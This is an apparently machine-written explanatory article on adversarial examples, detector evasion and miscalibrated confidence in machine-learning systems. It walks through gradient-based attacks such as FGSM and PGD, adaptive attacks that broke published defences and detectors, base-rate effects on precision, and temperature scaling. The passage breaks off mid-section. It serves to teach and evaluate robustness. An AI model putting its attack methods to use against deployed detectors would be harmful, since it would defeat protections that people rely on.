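# Adversarial inputs, evaded detectors and miscalibrated confidence in deployed machine-learning systems

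## The three failures and how they are measured

A machine-learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect many inputs with the right answers, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them, or files labelled malicious or harmless. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs mostly match those answers. Engineers test the resulting program, called a model, on examples they held back from training. If it gets 95% of those right, its accuracy is 95%, and people usually decide to deploy a model based on this figure.

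A model's test score depends on the assumption that inputs in use will resemble the test examples and appear in about the same proportions. This assumption is often false on a road, in a hospital or on a mail server, and even a model with an accurately measured score can then fail in three ways. Someone can design an input to make it err. The people a detector should catch can find ways to evade it. The model's confidence can also differ from how often it is right, so that, for example, only 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

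All three failures are hard to see in a test score, because the score is an average over the test data and tells us little about conditions those data hardly contained. Their causes differ. Adversarial inputs and evasion require an adversary who deliberately tries to get a wrong answer. Confidence can become miscalibrated without an adversary, when the data in use differ from the data on which engineers built and tested the model, which researchers call distribution shift. Researchers have mostly studied attacks and distribution shift separately. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, leaves ordinary inaccuracy out of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of work, sets natural shifts aside when defining robustness.

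The difference also affects how long a new test result stays useful. A hospital that suspects its patient population has changed can check a few hundred recent cases and rely on the result for a while. A company that re-tests its spam filter learns how well it handles last month's spam, but spammers may already have changed their methods.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built or altered to make a model give a wrong output. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines it in nearly the same words. NIST's glossary defines it more narrowly as a "modified testing sample", which suggests that the attacker starts from an ordinary input and changes it. The wider definition is more useful outside image recognition, because a fraudster may write a web page from scratch instead of modifying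 an existing one.

Adversarial inputs are older than today's neural networks. In 2004 two groups of researchers showed that spammers could get past simple statistical spam filters by changing the content of their messages. In 2013 two other groups found that they could also fool a neural network by following its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input raise the network's error fastest. Tekeste and colleagues complain that many later surveys treat 2014 as the start of the field.

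Researchers set a perturbation budget, which limits how much an attacker may change an input. Without a limit, the attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, and the model would be right to change its answer. If x is the original input, x′ the altered one and D a measure of the distance between them, the attacker must keep D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε is the budget. For images, a common choice of D is the infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Under this norm, all pixel values may change at once, but none by more than ε.

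A typical budget is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets an attacker move each value up or down by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. A person will see faint noise or nothing at all. But even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and the attacker can choose the direction of each change separately, which allows an enormous number of combinations.

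With a budget in place, robustness has an exact definition. Carlini and colleagues give it as the average, over inputs x with right answers y, of the worst loss that the attacker can cause within the budget:

E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) < ε of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here f(x′) is the model's output on the altered input and L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Ordinary testing leaves out the "max" and estimates an average, which a few hundred or thousand random inputs can do decently. The maximum is much harder to estimate. For most models nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers run the best attacks they have. A successful attack proves that the weakness exists, but an attack may fail only because it was a poor one, so a model's measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its true worst-case accuracy.

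Random testing can't replace a deliberate search for failures either. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Those odds don't apply to someone who looks for the failure on purpose.

Carlini and colleagues admit that the setting of small pixel changes is "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They defend it on the grounds that a model which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, so the test is worth passing even though a pass doesn't show much. For some systems, limiting the size of the change makes no sense. Malware writers don't care how many bytes they change as long as the program still does its damage, so the only constraint worth specifying is that the program must keep working.

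### Threat models

The budget is one part of a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Some attackers are content with any wrong answer, while others need a particular one. An attacker facing a malware filter usually wants malware classified as harmless, since hardly anyone gains from getting a harmless program blocked. The limits on what the attacker can change include the budget and the point of access. Editing the pixel values of a stored image is much easier than painting something on an object and relying on a camera to capture it from the right angle.

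Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim that a system is robust is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Results also become impossible to compare. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that attack success rates from different threat models shouldn't be compared directly. If one team fools a classifier 90% of the time with full control of every pixel, and another fools a car's camera 20% of the time with a sticker, we can't tell from those two figures which system is safer.

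Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters and, in NIST's definition, its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and can at most send inputs and look at the outputs, which sometimes include a confidence score. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the parameters. Researchers grant white-box access to measure the worst case. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a given budget also withstands the black-box ones, whereas testing only black-box attacks can miss weaknesses that a white-box attacker could exploit.

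Secrecy protects a model less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, black-box attackers need few queries, typically under 1,000 with recent methods, according to NIST. Second, adversarial examples can transfer, which means that they succeed against models other than the one they were built on. An attacker can therefore build an example on his own model, without access to the target, and then try it on the target. Researchers are still studying why transfer works, but several papers that NIST cites found that different models for the same task have similar boundaries between classes, so an input that crosses the boundary in one model has a fair chance of crossing it in another. Carlini and colleagues therefore adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a defender may keep a replaceable key secret but should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

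An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to defeat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds the condition that the attacker builds it after the defender has completely specified the defence, and can attack again if the defender then changes anything. Adaptive attacks are needed because existing attacks were developed against existing defences. A new defence may stop those attacks by accident, for instance by scrambling the gradient they follow, without removing the adversarial examples, which can still be found by other methods.

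For a stricter measure, the same paper advises researchers to run many attacks and score each image by the attack that did best on it. Suppose that two attacks each fool a model on 50 of 100 images. Reported separately, each attack leaves the model with 50% accuracy. But if they succeed on different images, an attacker who can use both fools the model on all 100, which leaves it with 0% accuracy.

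Even authors who know this tend to test their own defences too gently. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the defences' creators had already attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have broken them all, and the team concluded that nobody can automate such testing. How far a robustness figure can be trusted therefore depends on how hard people tried to break the defence and whether any of them wanted to succeed.

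### Detectors and the base rate

A detector is a model that flags inputs of one kind, such as malware, AI-written text or patients who are developing a disease. It gives each input a score, and its operators choose a threshold above which inputs are flagged. Two rates describe its performance at that threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of inputs it should flag that are flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of inputs it should not flag that are flagged anyway. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either, so operators have to trade missed cases against false alarms.

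To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the chance that the detector scores a random target input above a random harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

AUROC is convenient, but it can mislead badly because it averages performance over all thresholds, while a deployed detector uses only one. If a detector scores 5 of every 100 harmless files above all the malware and the other 95 below it, its AUROC is 0.95. But a company that can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 1% would catch no malware with it, because the highest scores all belong to harmless files. A second detector might score half the malware above every harmless file and do no better than chance on the rest. Its AUROC would be only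 0.75, but it would catch half the malware with no false positives, which makes it the better choice for most security work.

Neither rate answers the question that a person facing a flag actually has: how likely is it that the flag is right? That share is the precision, and it depends on the base rate b, the share of all inputs that really are of the kind sought:

precision = b·TPR / (b·TPR + (1 − b)·FPR)

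The numerator is the share of all inputs that the detector flags correctly. The denominator is that share plus the share of all inputs that are harmless but flagged by mistake. For example, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% might receive 10,000 inputs.

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
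| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |

The detector is the same in every row. On a test set that is half targets and half harmless inputs, nearly all of its flags are correct. At a base rate of 1%, slightly more than half of its flags are wrong, because 1% of the large harmless group outnumbers 90% of the small target group. Someone who hears "1% false positives" and concludes that a flag is 99% certain has confused the share of harmless inputs that are flagged with the share of flags that are wrong.

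At the 1% base rate, raising the true-positive rate to 100% only increases the share of flags that are correct from 48% to 50%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% increases it to about 90%. This is why the low-false-positive end of the ROC curve matters so much.

Evasion causes a detector to miss more targets and makes its flags less reliable. If the targets in the 1% row learn to disguise themselves and the true-positive rate drops from 90% to 30%, the detector misses 70 of the 100 targets instead of 10. It still produces 99 false flags but only 30 correct ones, so a flag is now right 23% of the time. Harmless people make up a larger share of those flagged, even though their behavior hasn't changed.

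### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1, where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the right answer and P̂ the stated confidence. No real model meets this exactly, and no finite test could confirm it, because hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence.

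Researchers measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and comparing the mean confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a handful of cases.

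The expected calibration error, or ECE, weights the gaps by those numbers:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_bin / N) · |accuracy − mean confidence|

where n_bin is the number of predictions in the bin and N the total. Say that a model makes 100 predictions at 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap in the 0.9 bin is 0.2 and the gap in the 0.6 bin is zero. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. One could read this as "off by ten points", but that isn't what a user meets. A user who acts only on the confident answers gets the full gap of twenty.

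Errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose a hospital group pools predictions made with 0.9 confidence at two sites, and they are right 100% of the time at one site and 80% at the other. If each site contributes the same number of predictions, the bin's accuracy is 90% and its calibration gap is zero, even though the confidence is wrong at both sites.

Another measure, the Brier score, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which here is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. For the 200 predictions above, it is 0.245. If the model had given 0.7 instead of 0.9 to the first hundred, the ECE would be zero and the Brier score 0.225. A model that gave 0.65, the overall share of right answers, to every prediction would also have an ECE of zero, but its Brier score would be 0.2275. The difference of 0.0025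 reflects how well the first model separates safer answers from riskier ones, which ECE does not measure.

Accuracy and calibration are separate properties. A model that is right 95% of the time but always reports a confidence of 0.70 is accurate, yet has an ECE of 0.25. A malware detector that assigns a probability of 0.01 to every file on a network where 1% of files are malware is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it is useless for telling malware from clean files. Its Brier score is still very good, at about 0.01, because a constant low probability scores well whenever the event is rare. Calibration is also separate from ranking. Halving all of a detector's scores leaves its AUROC unchanged but destroys any calibration it had.

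A change in the base rate can ruin calibration without any adversary. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on data that are half targets, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the input is a target. They then install it where targets make up 1% of inputs, and nothing else changes. The odds before looking at the input are now 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so an input that still scores 0.9 has odds of 9 to 99 of being a target, a probability of about 8%.

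### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

Much of the modern work on calibration goes back to Guo and colleagues. Other researchers had found in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-way decisions, but Guo's team found that this was no longer true of the much larger networks of 2017. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of LeNet, an old five-layer design, was close to its accuracy. ResNet, a newer 110-layer design, was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%. Across the image and text datasets in the study, ECE was usually between 4% and 10%.

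The team's explanation is that training minimises a loss that falls as the network puts more probability on the right answer. Once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence in them. It then shows the same confidence on new images, where it is right less often. In one training run, the test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the network's probabilities on test data got worse. Larger networks and weaker regularisation (the techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely) were associated with worse calibration, though the team didn't claim to have shown cause.

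Temperature scaling is a simple repair for miscalibrated confidence. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number T, the temperature, before this conversion. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. For example, with two classes whose logits are 2.2 apart, softmax gives the leader a probability of 0.90 without scaling and 0.75 with T = 2. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of held-out examples. Scaling never changes the order of the classes, so the classifier's answers and accuracy stay the same.

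Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced the 110-layer ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method that fits a whole matrix of numbers raised the same network's ECE to 25.49%, because it had far too many parameters for the examples available. Temperature scaling helped little where calibration was already good. On a set of Reuters news articles, the ECE went from 0.85% to 0.91%.

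These results assume, as Guo and colleagues state, that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Temperature scaling corrects the average overconfidence on data like those used to choose T. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer image models, such as Vision Transformers, were better calibrated than those of Guo's day. But after temperature scaling had removed each model's general over- or underconfidence, calibration error rose under distribution shift in every model tested.

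The claim that neural networks are overconfident applies to a particular generation of them. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that more recent image models are underconfident on familiar data, meaning they are right more often than their confidence implies. Higher accuracy had not brought better calibration either. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the recent model ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced both errors to about 0.02.

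They then degraded the images with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The older models became steadily more overconfident. The recent ones had lower calibration errors as the images got worse, partly because they had started out underconfident and shift raises confidence relative to accuracy. Temperature scaling, which improves calibration on familiar data, removes that initial underconfidence. For one of the recent models, EVA, the scaled version had a higher ECE than the unscaled one at the two highest levels of severity, by 0.018 and 0.034. These tests involved no adversary, but someone who alters images on purpose can attack a model's confidence as well as its answer.

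Calibration results from web photographs didn't fully carry over to medicine either. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the older family of designs, were consistently better calibrated than transformers, whichever generation the models came from. A hospital that wants to know whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time has to test the model on its own patients, and test it again when the patient population changes.

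## Image classifiers and the defences that did not hold

Researchers have studied adversarial examples mostly on image classifiers, models that name what a picture shows. Pictures suit this work because a program can change pixel values by exact amounts, and a person can see at a glance whether the result still shows the same object.

Much of the modern field grew out of an experiment that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change that would make the network output a chosen wrong class. The search succeeded for every image on every network they studied, and people could hardly tell the changed images from the originals. AlexNet, a large network for photographs, labelled a whole set of the changed images as ostriches.

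The size of the change doesn't explain this result. On MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, the team added random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. It got none right when the changes were adversarial, although those changes were only about one-sixteenth as large.

The same changes could also fool a network trained on different images. The team split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Adversarial examples built on one network produced an error rate of 5.9% on the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the team made the changes about 60% larger, the error rate rose to 43%, while equally large noise produced 2.7%.

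Szegedy and his co-authors guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets that are so improbable that an ordinary test never hits one, but so numerous that almost every image has one nearby. A year later, two of them co-wrote a paper that proposed a simpler explanation.

### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts with the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one. A linear classifier multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score. It assigns the input to one class if the score is positive and to the other if the score is negative.

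Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε and wants to raise the score. He should raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each term of the sum then grows by ε|wᵢ|, so the score grows by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where n is the number of input values and m the mean absolute weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the score moves by about 47. In a two-class model that turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, a score of 2.2 already means 90% confidence.

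Random noise of the same size moves the score far less, because most of its effects cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically moves by only about 0.12. The deliberate change moves it 388 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of values. With the same limit per pixel, a deliberate change can therefore move the score further in larger images.

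A neural network isn't linear, but software can compute its gradient at any given image, and the gradient works like a set of local weights. Goodfellow's team therefore proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a linear classifier, FGSM is the best possible attack within the budget. One linear model had a 1.6% error rate telling handwritten 3s from 7s, which rose to 99% under FGSM with a budget of a quarter of the pixel range. That budget is large, but people can still read the altered digits because MNIST images are almost pure black and white.

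A neural network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of the images altered by FGSM wrong, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%. Discarding its low-confidence answers would have removed few of the errors. Goodfellow and colleagues found one exception, an old design called a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to stored patterns. It got 55.4% of the altered images wrong, but its average confidence in those answers was 1.2%. However, the design copes badly with ordinary variation between images, and the team could not train deeper versions that resisted the attack and still fitted the training data.

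FGSM uses the gradient only at the starting image. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that it caused error rates of around 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 steps out of 255. Increasing the budget sixteenfold made little difference, probably because the direction that raises the loss at the original image is no longer the right one further away.

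### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one large one. It starts from a random point within the budget, moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and recomputes the gradient at the new image. If a step moves a pixel beyond the budget, PGD sets it back to the limit.

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) compared FGSM and PGD on a small MNIST classifier that got 98.63% of unaltered digits right. With a perturbation budget of 0.15 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, its accuracy fell to 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under 20 steps of PGD. An evaluator who tried only FGSM would have overestimated the classifier's robustness, since its accuracy under FGSM was nearly twice its accuracy under PGD.

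The most successful defence so far uses such attacks during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

The symbol θ stands for the network's parameters, and the expression after "min over θ of" is the worst-case loss that researchers use to define robustness. The attacker's problem is to find this inner maximum, and the trainer's is to find the θ that makes it as small as possible. In practice, the training program runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, then adjusts the parameters so that the network labels the altered images correctly. It repeats this for each batch, so every attack is computed against the latest version of the network.

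The method depends on how well PGD solves the inner problem, since training against a poor attack leaves the model vulnerable to better ones. Mądry's team found indirect evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find inputs with much higher loss, though they admitted that isolated ones could exist.

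Training a network against a weak attack such as FGSM can leave it open to stronger ones. Goodfellow's team had used FGSM training to cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured this with the same attack they had trained on. Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, networks trained this way learned the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. They also found that small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, even though ordinary training could make them accurate.

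On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a large network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps. The team called this performance "still far from satisfactory". The defence's importance became clear only when other researchers tried and failed to break it.

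### What the defences' own tests had missed

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers ordinary accuracy, so many researchers looked for less demanding defences. Several papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed that their defences withstood white-box attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-tested nine of these defences and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Some passed the image through a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others changed the image or the network at random, so the gradient for one run was wrong for the next. Others used such long chains of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large.

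The re-test broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The table below compares the creators' results with the later ones for some of these defences. The last row shows adversarial training.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the creators' attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse encoding of pixel values, plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Replacing the image with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
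| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

The creators had tested their defences against white-box attackers, but they had mostly made the attacker give up too early. The team behind random resizing attacked a small, fixed set of the possible random patterns and dismissed a broader attack as computationally "impossible". The re-test averaged the gradient over many random patterns, which brought accuracy to zero. The creators of the defence in the second row had assumed that nobody could attack it as a whole, because the gradient vanished in its long computation, but a rough substitute for the gradient worked.

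The original results for the coarse pixel encoding already gave reason to doubt its evaluation. The model kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from a different model. Since a white-box attacker can also use any black-box attack, the white-box attack must have been a poor one. On re-testing, the encoding combined with adversarial training was weaker than adversarial training alone, because the combined defence had been trained with the same poor attack.

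Researchers took this criticism seriously. According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any papers on new defences tested them against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Most of the thirteen defences that this team then broke had gone through such tests, but the tests had missed their weaknesses.

Researchers often overestimated how robust their defence was because they tested it with an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without redesigning the attack for their own. Others built attacks that were more complicated than necessary, which made it harder to notice when part of the attack wasn't working. In several cases, the attack maximised a quantity that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect search could have ended with an image that the model still classified correctly. Tramèr's team broke the defences using only methods that were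 already in the literature, and most of the defences ended up no more robust than a baseline model.

The team chose the thirteen defences to cover different strategies, not at random, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for all published defences. But the team didn't choose them for being easy to break, and in all but one case the researchers who proposed the defence acknowledged that the attacks worked. The team claims only that these researchers had not shown their ideas to work, not that the ideas are worthless.

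I think that's hard to put down to carelessness.

The builder of a defence has to show that no attack within the threat model succeeds, while an attacker needs to find only one that does. A builder whose own attack fails also has a strong incentive to treat the failure as evidence that the defence works.

### Detecting adversarial examples

Classifying altered images correctly is hard, so it might be easier to detect them and refuse to answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors built on this idea. Some used a second neural network to tell natural images from adversarial ones, some ran statistical tests, and some blurred the image or added randomness to see whether the classifier's answer changed.

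The ten detectors were first tested against an attacker who didn't know that a detector was present, which is the easiest case for the defence. Six did much worse than their creators had believed, largely because the creators had tested them against weak attacks. The first stage of one detector had caught 80% of adversarial examples on ImageNet with no false positives. Against a stronger attack on MNIST, it caught 62% and wrongly flagged 37% of natural images.

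All ten detectors failed when the attacker knew about them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. On MNIST, for example, a detector trained on adversarial examples caught 98.5% of them when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who took the detector into account succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger.

The best of the ten detectors ran the network many times, switching off a different random part of it each time, and flagged images on which the outputs varied. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of the examples made by an attacker unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, as the detector still caught 60%. They worked out why and redesigned the attack, which then succeeded 98% of the time. The new version needed changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, but people still couldn't see them.

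A later proof gives reason to distrust claims of easy detection in general. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε could build a classifier robust at distance ε/2. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image x if it classifies x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the right class or rejects the input.

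The classifier takes an altered image x′ within ε/2 of x and runs the detector on it. If the detector gives a class, the classifier outputs that class, which must be right because x′ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the class the detector gives it. The search always succeeds, since x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. The input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its class is also right.

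The search would take far too long on a real network to produce a usable classifier, but Tramèr uses the construction to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known figure in 2021, without extra training data, was about 79%. The claims for 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined implied classifiers far better than any that existed, though none of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough.

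The detector claims could be true if a slow classifier can be that robust. Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness, and that the evidence suggests the main obstacle is a shortage of training data. His construction needs no more data than the detector did. This argument depends on current knowledge and could change. It also doesn't rule out detectors that catch careless attackers, which may be useful even though they give no worst-case protection.

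### Why adversarial examples exist

Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separated adversarial examples from ordinary images, which makes detection harder. One of the ten detectors, for example, used the network's internal values to measure how typical an image was of its assigned class. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial version scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

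Goodfellow's linear account explains some of this. If networks behave almost linearly, adversarial examples fill broad regions instead of tiny pockets, and networks that learn similar weights will share them. The team found some support for this: when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

Later measurements count against the linear account. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow a different linear rule in each region of inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced these regions along straight lines between images. If the linear account were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes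 that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. But neighbouring regions can have almost the same slope, so the number of boundaries doesn't show how far the network departs from linearity.

The part of the argument about many dimensions doesn't depend on the network being linear. If you add random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of an image's 150,528 values, the noisy copy is typically about 39 units from the original in straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Suppose a classifier gets 99% of such copies right and the boundary of the region where it errs is roughly flat. That boundary is then only 0.23 units from the original, about 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. On this view, a classifier with any appreciable error rate on noisy images will also have errors very close to clean ones. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*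 (2026) studies the question mathematically for the main family of image networks.

Geometry explains why a small change can be enough, but not why different networks misclassify images after the same change. To explain these shared errors, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the class. Ordinary networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything that raises accuracy, and an attacker can alter them with only a small change to the image.

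To test whether adversarial alterations carry useful information about the classes, researchers slightly altered training images so that a network mistook them for another class, then relabelled them as that class. A picture that a person would still see as a dog was now labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones. It classified them correctly far more often than chance. The visible content of the training images could not have taught it to do that, so the tiny alterations must have carried useful information about the classes.

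Other networks trained on similar data would pick up the same patterns, which explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The experiment doesn't prove that every adversarial example works this way, and it is compatible with the geometric argument, which concerns the size of the change and not its content. It does suggest that making a network robust can reduce its accuracy, because if some of that accuracy comes from fragile patterns, a network that ignores them has less information to use.

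### What held, and what it costs

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifier robustness, tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 30 on its ImageNet list, at 4/255. Because the attacks are fixed, the scores are more trustworthy for adversarial training, which leaves gradients usable by the attacks, than for a new kind of defence that might need an attack designed for it.

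*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested some of the ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images, with perturbations of up to 4/255. The table lists five of them, not necessarily the leaderboard's best.

| Network and year | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered images | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, 2020 | 68.9 | 70.5% | 43.7% | 40.0% |
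| Wide ResNet, 2024 | 68.9 | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| XCiT-L, 2022 | 103.8 | 75.8% | 52.1% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt-S, 2023 | 50.3 | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| Swin-B, 2024 | 87.8 | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% |

Between 2020 and 2024, the accuracy of the same Wide ResNet design under AutoAttack rose by only 2.4 points. The smaller ConvNeXt did much better than either version, so much of the progress seems to have come from newer designs. PGD alone, even with 100 steps, overstated the accuracy of these five networks by 2.5 to 6 points. The best of them still fails on nearly half the images when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255.

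It is harder to say exactly how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment, it lowered the same network's accuracy by about eight points. On ImageNet, the models in the table classify between 70% and 79% of unaltered images correctly, while the recent ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested for calibration got 86.2%. But that gap also reflects differences in design and size, and *VanillaBench* points out the same problem in comparisons between leaderboards.

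Adversarial training gives no proof that a stronger attack won't succeed. Randomized smoothing does give one, for a limited class of changes. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each, and outputs the most common answer. If the attacker moves the image slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies still largely overlaps the old one, so the shares of the vote can shift only so far. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that the answer can't change as long as the attacker moves the image by less than

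R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

in Euclidean distance. Here p₁ is the probability of the top class under noise, p₂ that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

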